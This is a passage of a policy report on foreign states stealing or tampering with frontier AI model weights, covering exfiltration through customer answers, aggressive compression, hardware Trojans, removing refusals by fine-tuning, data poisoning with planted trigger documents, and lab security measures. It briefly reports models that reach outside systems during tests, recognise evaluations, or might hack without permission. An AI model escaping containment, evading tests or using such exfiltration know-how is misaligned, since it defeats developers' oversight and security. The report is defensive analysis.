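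A slow transfer also gives defenders more chances to notice it. Suppose they have a 1 per cent chance of catching the thief on any given day. The thief would have an 89 per cent chance of finishing an 11.6-day transfer, but only a 31 per cent chance of finishing a 116-day transfer.

A developer can block almost all outgoing data while a model is still in training, but a model on sale has to send its answers to customers. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, at about 30 kilobytes per person, the service sends out three terabytes a day in text alone, three times the size of the trillion-weight model. A thief who could hide stolen data in a thousandth of that traffic would have the whole one-terabyte model in 11 months.

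RAND's 5 per cent cap would be awkward for this imaginary service, because it allows about 260 English words a second and the service needs nearly six million. RAND lets a developer divide a service into many separate protected machines, each with its own copy of the weights and presumably its own cap, but an intruder who controlled many of them could combine what leaked from each. The specialists argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. For a large public service, these figures support the sceptics unless the developer splits the system very finely. Caps look far more practical for research machines, which need to send out much less.

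The size of model weights doesn't protect them from an insider who can carry a drive out of the building, since a terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Size also doesn't protect the ideas behind a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that some of the most valuable techniques are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Linwei Ding's documents were small enough to go unnoticed in Google's everyday traffic, where a terabyte of weights should have been easier to detect.

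### What compression changes

Compression makes weights smaller and so weakens this defence. Companies already compress models, but they stop before the model becomes slow or performs badly. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more a thief could compress the weights as a result.

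In their scenario, the intruder already controls a server that answers customers' questions, and can read the unencrypted weights. The intruder is not an employee and can't plug in a drive. The developer limits outgoing traffic to what customers need and checks that everything leaving the server looks like a normal answer. The intruder therefore has to hide the stolen data in ordinary-looking answers sent to accounts they control. The researchers leave aside how the intruder got in, which for most attackers would be the hardest part.

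The scores are for the repaired copies of two small open-weight models from Alibaba. The test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets about 25 per cent of answers right.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than the original | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | – | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | – | 70.5 |
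| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model performed almost as well after it was compressed to a fourteenth of its size. The researchers repaired it using about a billion tokens of text, roughly a seven-thousandth of what Alibaba had used to train it. An existing method that compressed the model to the same size left it no better than guessing. This is strong evidence that a thief has to move less data than the developer's model file contains.

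The evidence for larger models is weaker. The 7B model lost 22 points when it was compressed 11-fold, although the researchers had repaired it with only a twentieth as much text. They also suggest that Llama-3-70B, a bigger model from Meta, could be compressed 160-fold. They based that figure on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and did not test whether the model could still answer questions. Nobody has published such a test on a model close to the size of the leading ones.

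To estimate the effect on a theft, Brown and colleagues considered a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, about the size they assumed for GPT-4. They divided its compressed size by the amount of data an intruder could hide in a day's answers. The table uses their formula and their highest assumptions, that the intruder controls 200,000 accounts and can hide data in a tenth of each answer.

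| What an average user receives each day | Time without compression | Time if the weights are 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper's headline claim, that compression cuts a theft from months to days, is for the case with one image a day. It depends on shrinking the weights by a factor of 32, which is more than the researchers achieved in any test of a model's abilities. They did achieve a factor of 14 with little loss, which would cut 118 days to about eight and a half. The assumed number of accounts is also high, at about ten times the size of the reseller network that Anthropic found. With 20,000 accounts, every time in the table would be ten times longer.

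The type of output affects the time needed to steal the weights even more than compression does. Adding one image a day to the text cuts that time by a factor of about 50. A developer can avoid much of this risk by generating images, speech and video on separate servers and letting the machines that hold the language model send out only text.

The researchers assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the intruder on any day. On that assumption, compression raises the chance of a successful theft from 0.2 to 83 per cent for a text-only service, but only from 89 to over 99 per cent for one with images. They had no data to support that detection rate, and they did not consider that a more active intruder might be easier to catch. Their estimates of how long a theft would take are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for predicting real thefts.

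Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights themselves. One was to train a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 per cent. Another was to rearrange the weights regularly, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker who knew about this could undo it with little effort for a single layer, though rebuilding the whole model looked much harder.

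The researchers preferred a watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records when and where the developer made a particular copy. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and the code survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. This was a light test, since a thief might use a billion tokens to repair a compressed copy. The researchers also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark can't stop a theft, and it helps an investigation only if the developer obtains the stolen copy.

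### A chip that leaks its own model

A thief might also tamper with the hardware before the victim buys it. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's design that the chip's owner doesn't know about. The Trojan added about 1 per cent to the chip's logic and hid one byte of the weights in each burst of normal Wi-Fi traffic. With a good connection, a nearby receiver could within two hours collect the weights of the largest of the four small models tested.

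The demonstration has little direct bearing on the leading AI models. The attacker would have to design or manufacture the chip, or have help from someone who did, and then stay within Wi-Fi range, about 30 to 50 metres indoors. The prototype did not include an AI chip, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. Servers in data centres seldom use Wi-Fi. The method also sends only one byte per burst, at 1,000 bursts a second, so a terabyte would take 32 years to send. It is a more realistic threat to small models in devices such as cameras.

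A similar change to a data-centre chip would be more dangerous if it leaked an encryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long. For SL4, RAND recommends that developers check the design of all the hardware they use, and it names network cards and AI chips as particularly large gaps.

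## What would a foreign state gain from stolen AI assets?

The value of a stolen AI asset depends on what the thief already has. A state with plenty of AI chips and good engineers could use almost anything it stole from an American AI company, but it could soon produce much of the same thing on its own. A state with neither could do little with a stolen chip design, though its spies could read a customer's stolen documents the same day.

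| Asset | What a thief could do at once | What else the thief would need |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model without an account or anyone watching | AI chips and software to run it; far more chips, and data, to improve it |
| Training data | See which skills the company is teaching its models | Chips and engineers to train a model on it |
| Research methods | Copy what worked and skip what failed | Engineers who understand them, and chips |
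| Chip and data-centre designs | Study them | Factories, specialised software and years of engineering |
| Customers' data | Read it | People or software to sort it |

Customer data is the easiest of these assets for a spy to use. People give AI models source code, contracts and draft policies, and AI companies keep many of these conversations for a time. Anthropic learned about Chinese police and surveillance work by accident, from requests that Chinese companies had passed to Claude. An intelligence service that broke into an American AI company's records could learn similar things about Americans. Hackers linked to China have often stolen this kind of material from other companies.

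A Chinese company can buy some training data instead of stealing it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

Research methods may stay useful longer than a model does. If a method halves the computing power needed for training, a lab can use it for every later model too. That would especially help Chinese labs, which Anthropic says have world-class talent but too little computing power. Records of failed experiments would also help them avoid spending scarce computing power on repeating those experiments. Chip designs, such as those Linwei Ding took from Google, are the slowest to use because someone still has to manufacture the chips.

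### Why the theft of weights could be grave

Developers spend months of work and large sums on computing to train a leading model, while a thief pays only for the break-in. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to disguise a model's weights in a chip's memory, argues that a competitor with stolen weights could run or retrain the model at "negligible marginal cost", and that this would eliminate the developer's competitive advantage entirely.

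A thief could also use the model without the developer monitoring it or cutting off access, because the copy would run on computers the developer doesn't control. The stolen model would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove those refusals. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 on computing to remove nearly all the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 models.

Hacking is the clearest example of an ability that a state could gain directly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, that British and American government institutes published in July 2026. In one test, models tried to turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is to run any code the attacker likes, while the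 best closed models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the comparison exaggerates what an ordinary customer could do with those models. It is still the right comparison for stolen weights, because those safeguards wouldn't restrict a thief either. Chinese hackers could already run K3 as they liked, but these results suggest they would still have gained a lot from a stolen American model. The size of the gap in the models' ability to write attacks is uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark.

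Some evidence suggests that the Chinese military wants American models' abilities. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, described in SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026), found that several institutions linked to the military had used American models' answers to train defence systems. These researchers got at least some of what they wanted without stealing any weights.

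Theft could also lead companies to rush AI development. A company that is six months ahead can spend some of that time testing a model before releasing it. If a rival may copy the model at any moment, the company can't rely on keeping its lead and has less reason to wait. But theft also makes racing less rewarding, because a rival gets for free what the company paid to train. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be stronger. American companies also race each other, so perfect security against China would remove only part of the pressure to rush.

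In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets as the most important priority. The paper discloses that three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI labs. The ranking reflects the experts' opinions and does not measure how much a theft would matter.

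### The cost of running a stolen model

A thief who stole a model would save only the cost of training it, and the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that running it would be cheap. Many models now give better answers if they work on a question for longer, and whoever runs the model pays for that computing every time. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers a scenario in which companies stop enlarging their training runs and instead use 100 times as much computing to answer questions. He estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year as chips and methods improve, so a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $25 million to match a year later and about $6 million the year after that. Anyone who ran the stolen model on the scale of today's leading models would spend much more on running it than they had saved by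 stealing it.

Ord's scenario has only partly happened. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing to answer, but that larger training runs still help. Ord also considers a future in which companies use a lot of computing to produce excellent answers and then train the next model on them. The weights would then contain the benefit of that extra computing, so stealing them would be worth more.

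China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States. Just Security, an online journal, puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing behind leading models. If both figures count the same chips, which they may not, China has about 16 per cent. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that a country in this position can still give enough chips to a few important projects, but can't support as many leading companies or serve as many users.

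An intelligence service running a stolen model wouldn't need to serve many users. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, just enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each. At 4 bits each, the weights would fill about half of that memory. A few hundred such servers would cost a state little by military standards and could run many hacking attempts at once.

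The shortage of chips is therefore a good reason to think that a stolen model would not transform China's economy, but not that it would be useless to the MSS or the PLA. *CloakLM*'s "negligible" cost is plausible for limited use by either of them, and Ord's high cost is plausible for use across the economy.

### Cheaper ways to get a good model

A stolen model is worth only as much as it adds to what the thief could get legally, or at least more easily. Chinese companies publish the weights of models that are not far behind the best American ones, so any state can download them. Estimates of the gap vary:

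| Source | How far Chinese models are behind |
|---|---|
| Just Security | About seven months on average since 2023 |
| Epoch AI's scores, September 2026 | Between four and five months |
| China Daily, October 2026 | About 3 per cent in performance |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Possibly up to nine months |

The second estimate comes from comparing models' scores on an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026. The first American model to beat that score was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released on 5 March, more than four months earlier. The scores are uncertain by a few points.

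*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper China Daily, calls the 3 per cent gap it reports the smallest on record. A percentage like this is hard to interpret. K3 also scored about 3 per cent below Claude Fable 5, the highest scorer in Epoch AI's September data, but the index has no natural zero, so adding 100 points to every score would shrink the percentage without bringing the models any closer together.

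The most recent estimate is less favourable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, attributes this to export controls, the state of China's chip industry and a crackdown on distillation.

Distillation is the main alternative to theft. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory says it shortens Chinese companies' development times and cuts their costs. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that the American company's computers produce the answers that Chinese labs train on, which leaves the labs' own chips free. Once one Chinese lab has learned from an American model, others can distil from that lab's model.

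This makes stealing weights less worthwhile, at least for a company that only wants a better product. But if American companies get better at stopping distillation, stealing weights will become more attractive. Stolen weights would also make distillation easier, since the thief could ask the model unlimited questions, read its full reasoning and see the probability it gave to every word.

### Does know-how travel with the file?

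Research on stolen weapons designs gives another reason to expect a smaller gain. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare two rising powers that tried to copy the leading weapons of their time. Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's, but a century later China struggled to match American stealth fighters, even though it could use hackers and buy foreign technology. The Gillis think weapons have become so complex that copying one now requires most of the skills needed to invent it.

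Engineers don't write down everything they know. The Washington Post's *Is China’s Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, an article by the same two researchers, gives the example of Fogbank, a material in American nuclear warheads. The people who made it in the 1980s retired or moved on without leaving proper records. The US Navy later spent $69 million and more than ten years working out how to make it again. A spy who stole the surviving files would have been unlikely to reproduce it any more easily.

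Tiny mistakes can also ruin a complicated machine. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in tests. Missing know-how delayed the project by many years, but China has since fitted Chinese-made engines to its J-20 stealth fighter.

Weights are at least a partial exception to this argument. A blueprint describes a machine that someone still has to build, whereas a file of weights is the finished product, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. The weights already reflect much of the know-how that went into training. A thief would still need to know how the parts of the model fit together, and might have to rewrite the software for different chips, but this is ordinary work for engineers who already run large models.

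Stolen weights would not be enough to make the next model. They don't show which training data the company rejected, which experiments failed or how its engineers kept thousands of chips working together. To learn that, the thief would need the company's research methods and probably some of its people. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies fully to chip designs, which are useless without precise manufacturing.

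They also found that stolen information helps most when the thief is "almost there", meaning it has only a few problems left to solve. Chinese AI labs are in that position, so they could probably make good use of a stolen model. But a lab that close would soon have caught up with that particular model without stealing it.

### What six months are worth

Since September 2024 the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year. Suppose a rival is 7 points behind the leader and improving at the same speed. It would normally take six months to reach the leader's present level:

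7 points ÷ 14 points a year = 0.5 years

A rival that steals the leader's model immediately catches up with the leader. What happens next depends on what the rival can do with the model. The table starts the leader at 165, roughly where the trend stood in early September 2026.

| Months after the theft | Leader | Rival that steals nothing | Rival that can only run the stolen model | Rival that can build on it as fast as the leader |
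|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 | 158 | 165 | 165 |
| 3 | 168.5 | 161.5 | 165 | 168.5 |
| 6 | 172 | 165 | 165 | 172 |
| 12 | 179 | 172 | 172 | 179 |

A rival that can only run the stolen model stops benefiting from it after six months, when its own models have become just as good. It is then 7 points behind the leader again. A rival that can train the model further, or use it to speed up its own research, may keep some of the gain. To keep all of it, the rival would have to improve the model as fast as the leader improves its own, which would be hard with fewer chips.

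Faster progress has made stolen models go out of date sooner. Before reasoning models appeared, the index rose by about 6 points a year, so a 7-point gap would have equalled 14 months of progress.

A slow theft is worth less for the same reason. Copying a terabyte at 100 kilobytes a second takes 116 days, during which both the leader and the rival improve by about 4.4 points. By the time the copy is complete, the stolen model is only 2.6 points better than the rival's own models, a gain of a little over two months. Slowing the theft can therefore protect much of a model's value even if the thief eventually copies the whole model.

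An intruder who can stay in the network could avoid this loss by taking each new model as it appears. The average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted 393 days. In the 393 days up to the release of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Epoch AI lists nine models that set a record when they came out, seven of them from OpenAI. An intruder inside one company for that long could have nearly kept up with the best models without doing any research, though no such theft is known. Repeated theft would also give defenders more chances to catch the intruder.

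Some points are more useful than others, although the illustration counts them all equally. K3 was only about 5 points behind the best American model on Epoch AI's index, but in the browser test it succeeded at none of the tasks that mattered most. If a spy agency needs a model that can break into browsers by itself, getting one six months early could give it enough time to enter many networks and hide there. It would keep that access after the model was out of date.

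### Tampering with data or weights

A spy who gets into an AI company's systems could also damage its models. Limits on outgoing data can hinder theft, because an intruder has to move perhaps a terabyte out of the network to steal a large model. They don't protect against damage, which may require adding only a small amount of text.

Data poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data that teach it to behave badly in particular circumstances. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a chosen phrase. Roughly the same number worked on the smallest model they tested and on one more than twenty times larger. An attacker would want something more useful, such as a model that writes code with a hidden flaw for certain customers, but that is probably harder to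 achieve. The largest model tested was also far smaller than the leading ones.

An attacker may be able to poison a model's training data without breaking in, because developers collect much of that data from the internet, including public collections of software. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that attackers are already planting malicious code in such collections, and that it could end up in the training data of new models.

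An intruder could also alter the weights directly. A developer can detect a change to a finished model by computing a digital fingerprint of the file and comparing it with one recorded earlier. Tampering is much harder to detect during training, because the weights are supposed to change constantly. A saboteur who only wanted to slow the company down could introduce small errors into a training run, which engineers might mistake for an ordinary bug.

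Tests may miss a hidden behaviour if they never include its trigger. Bengio and colleagues also report that models more often recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly worries that models published by Chinese companies may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The developers of those models control the training from the start, so they don't need to break in.

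Chinese state hackers are not publicly known to have poisoned or altered a leading American model. Tampering is still worth separating from theft, which mainly harms the developer and whoever the thief then attacks, because a flaw hidden in a popular model could reach all of its customers at once.

### Why agreements depend on weights staying put

Governments that want to limit dangerous AI would need to check that others kept to the limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China might do this. Much of the plan relies on finding and watching AI chips, because training a leading model takes so many of them. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, install cameras and check that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden training run.

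A stolen model would evade these checks. Scher and Thiergart worry that a state could divide a secret training run among data centres with as few as 5,000 chips each, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. But a thief could run a finished trillion-weight model on eight chips, and inspectors could not find every group of eight. An agreement on how countries may use a powerful model therefore works only if inspectors know where all the copies are. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

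Theft would also undermine an agreement between countries to stop training more powerful models. A country that was behind could steal the leading country's best model and catch up without breaking the rule on training. The leading country might therefore refuse to sign, or might hide its best work from inspectors.

Good security could also make an agreement seem less necessary. Scher and Thiergart point out that if export controls and very strong protection of weights kept the United States ahead, it could control the most advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while. This is less plausible now than it was in 2024, because Chinese developers are only months behind and securing American weights would not keep advanced AI in one country. Published weights also cannot be recalled, so rules that depend on knowing where every copy is could apply only to models more capable than the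 best open-weight ones.

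## What protects AI companies, and at what cost?

To prevent the theft of model weights, a developer has to control who can access them, what can leave its network and whom it employs. AI companies already do much of this to stop criminals and dishonest employees. The protections that might stop a leading intelligence service are mostly prototypes, and none of the five leading American developers has claimed in its safety framework that it could stop such a service.

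### The main protections

| Protection | What it should stop | Status | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies, fewer accounts with access | Stolen passwords, forgotten copies | In use | Someone who controls a remaining account |
| Approval by two people | One dishonest employee or stolen account | In use | Two people working together, or a careless approver |
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying the weights over the network | In use | Data hidden in customers' answers, or a drive carried out by hand |
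| Chips that shield weights in use | Someone who controls the server | On sale, not yet standard for research | Physical attacks on the machine |
| Staff vetting | Spies who apply for jobs | In use, unevenly | Someone a spy recruits later |
| Isolated networks | Intruders from the internet | Prototypes | Insiders, USB drives, accidental connections |

In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, meaning constant access rather than access for a single task. Anthropic's policy log (2026) shows that in 2024 the company was already planning to require a stated reason and a colleague's approval even for temporary access. It also planned to plant fake weights on its network, because anyone who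 opens a file that nobody has a good reason to open is probably an intruder.

Limiting how many people can access a model's weights greatly reduces the risk of insider theft. Suppose each person with access has a 1 per cent chance of secretly working for a foreign service. The chance of at least one spy is 63 per cent among 100 people and 18 per cent among 20. If copying the weights takes two people, both would have to be spies, and the chance of at least two among the 20 is under 2 per cent. Requiring two people helps less in practice, because one spy may recruit another, and a busy colleague may approve a plausible request without checking it.

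Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. An intruder could still hide stolen data in answers to customers. Models usually generate each word partly at random, so an intruder could encode data in the choice of words. To catch this, a separate computer can rerun a request with the same random numbers and flag an answer that doesn't match. Brown and colleagues cite research on this method, called inference verification, as a way to make hiding data harder. By October 2026 Anthropic had a prototype working on its live service, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). It built the prototype mainly to detect tampering, by checking that answers come from a particular set of weights.

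Confidential computing is meant to protect the decrypted weights of a running model by keeping them in a sealed area that even the server's administrator can't read. Before a key server releases the key to the weights, the machine must prove with a digital signature that it is running approved software. This would help against a hacked server or a dishonest employee of a cloud company. Nvidia's H100 chip supports confidential computing but does not encrypt its main memory. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract keys that such systems depend on.

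The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important way to improve AI security. In February 2026 Anthropic listed a study of using confidential computing throughout model development as a possible project (*Previous goals*, 2026). In April the company chose to work on inference verification and isolated networks instead.

Anthropic has built prototype isolated networks and run work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose, but its roadmap gives no figure. The company gave other work priority over physical security to match. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. But it still plans to move some of the systems that answer requests into isolated environments soon.

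Vetting is weaker for people further removed from the company's own staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without bioweapon filters between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside suppliers had vetted the contractors, and many of those suppliers had no screening that could stop even Anthropic's least capable category of attacker. The contractors could query the models but had no access to the weights.

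None of these measures stops distillation, because a distiller uses the model as a customer does. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company can measure only the distillation it detects. Even a 99 per cent cut to the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would leave 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used in its own distillation experiment.

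### Which attackers the companies say they can stop

Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary, and the companies describe their security so differently that readers can't easily rank them.

| Company | Date | Stated level of protection for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2026 | Aims to be "highly protected against most attackers'" attempts at theft |
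| OpenAI | May 2026 | Lists its controls but names no class of attacker |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Recommends RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do |
| xAI, now SpaceX's AI division | August 2025 | Enough to stop a motivated attacker who is not a state |
| Meta | February 2025 | For the most dangerous models, whatever is technically feasible and commercially practicable |

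Anthropic has published the most detail about its security. In May 2025 it described its new measures, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, as protection against non-state attackers. The same month it amended its policy so that its security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Previously the policy had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. The amended standard would therefore not have covered an engineer recruited in the way Yanjun Xu tried to recruit one at GE.

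Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4, the level meant to withstand standard operations by leading cyber powers, for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following it alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, explains that the old policy had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that a company pausing alone might fall behind less careful rivals. This argument has some force for theft, since a spy who wants any leading model will probably target the company with the weakest security.

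Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, before its target date of 1 July 2027 for a general hardening of its systems. It also says it can't assure any specific level of protection against future attackers.

Outsiders have published few tests of these claims. OpenAI has regular audits against common security standards, but such audits check that a company has suitable controls and follows them, not whether those controls would stop a foreign intelligence service. Some critics have questioned whether Anthropic meets its own standard, because employees of the cloud companies that host its models can physically reach the machines. In April 2025 the American consultancy Gladstone AI, relying heavily on interviews with unnamed people, concluded that the leading laboratories and their data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage.

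Work on RAND's highest security level, SL5, is at an early stage. The SL5 Task Force has been drafting designs that a company could adopt later. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof device for holding model weights eighth in importance, but someone still has to design and build one. Some of the necessary changes, particularly those to buildings and chips, take years, so a company that starts only when it needs SL5 will be too late.

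### What governments require and offer

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattack. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including outsiders and insiders. They must also keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the stored copies and use confidential computing where appropriate. The code does not require companies to withstand a top-priority state operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

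OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company can follow the code without telling the public much. It lists encryption, approval by several people, staff screening and restricted outgoing traffic under headings similar to the code's, but doesn't state which attackers these controls are meant to stop. The document is only the public summary of OpenAI's security framework, so European regulators may know more.

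The rules on reporting a theft differ widely. The European code gives a company five days to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights. California's law on frontier AI requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. A spy agency that used a stolen model quietly might not cause either, so California might never learn of the theft. In June Anthropic (2026) proposed an American rule that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

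Washington has relied more on voluntary agreements. AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 under which minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. As of early December, it was unclear whether these standards would cover the security of model weights. Standards that dealt only with testing and releasing models would do little to prevent theft.

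American intelligence agencies can give companies things they can't buy, such as warnings from intercepted communications and checks on job applicants against secret files. The government's AI plan of July 2025 told defence and intelligence agencies to help developers guard against hackers and insiders, and called for standards for high-security AI data centres. Gekker and colleagues recommend sharing classified warnings, adapting staff vetting to AI work and spending public money on protections that a company can't justify commercially. Public money makes sense because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people other than the developer, such as victims of hacking, so the developer has little financial reason to prevent it.

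### Slower research and fewer people in control

Improving security can take staff away from other work. In its hardening effort, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training and paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, so the disruption lasted a few months. Security can also slow research by limiting what colleagues can discuss. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun restricting some projects to approved staff, who could discuss them in shared offices only with others on the same project.

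The longest publicised delays of 2026 came from concerns about misuse and the models' own behaviour, not from efforts to keep Chinese spies out. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks because criminals might misuse it or the model might start hacking without permission, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). However, limits on outgoing traffic help against both a thief and a model that tries to get out.

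Without outside evaluators, the public would have only AI companies' word that their models are safe. But each evaluator with deep access is another person a spy could recruit and another network a hacker could enter. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them after asking its partners to keep tests off the internet by default and monitor them continuously.

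Anthropic has tried to reduce the conflict by bringing evaluators inside. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access". An evaluator who works on the company's machines can study a model closely without taking a copy, though the company can end the arrangement. Secrecy about defences is harder to reconcile with outside scrutiny. Anthropic removes details of its protections from its public roadmap so that attackers can't use them, but gives the full version to every full-time employee. A spy on the staff could read details withheld from independent security researchers.

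Restricting access also concentrates power. If a handful of people control a model that can do the work of a large research team, they could use it for their own ends with few witnesses. For models this capable, Anthropic's policy recommends controls that bind everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". Two-person approval can help prevent this kind of misuse as well as spying, provided that executives can't overrule it. Expensive protections could concentrate the industry too, because universities and start-ups, unlike large companies, usually can't afford an isolated data centre.

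### The effect on Chinese-born researchers

American AI research depends heavily on people from China. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. A company that treats everyone from China as a possible spy risks losing many of its best researchers.

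The best-known evidence comes from universities. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, conducted between late 2021 and early 2022, around the end of the China Initiative. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and many people who think about leaving never go.

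A later study of actual behaviour, *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to take a doctorate in the United States. Those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. The drop in staying is much smaller than the survey would suggest, and visa rules and better jobs in China may explain part of both declines. Neither study measures what happens when an AI company tightens its security, and the closest evidence is anecdotal. When the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, he attributed about 40 per cent of the decision to Anthropic's statements about China.

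Chinese intelligence takes a particular interest in people with ties to China, as suggested by the background reports that Ji Chaoqun bought. Chinese officials can also pressure relatives who still live there. Companies have good reason to warn staff about this and to help those who report being approached. But birthplace is a poor test of loyalty. Neither Dejan Karabasevic, who copied AMSC's source code, nor Kevin Mallory, who sold American secrets, was Chinese.

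Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in 1,000 Chinese-born researchers at American companies were passing on secrets. Shutting them all out would exclude 999 honest researchers for every spy, and some would take their knowledge to Chinese laboratories. American law also generally forbids employers from rejecting people because of their national origin. Limits on access and two-person approval avoid most of these problems, because they apply to everyone and don't require a manager to guess who is disloyal.

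### Are the costs worth paying?

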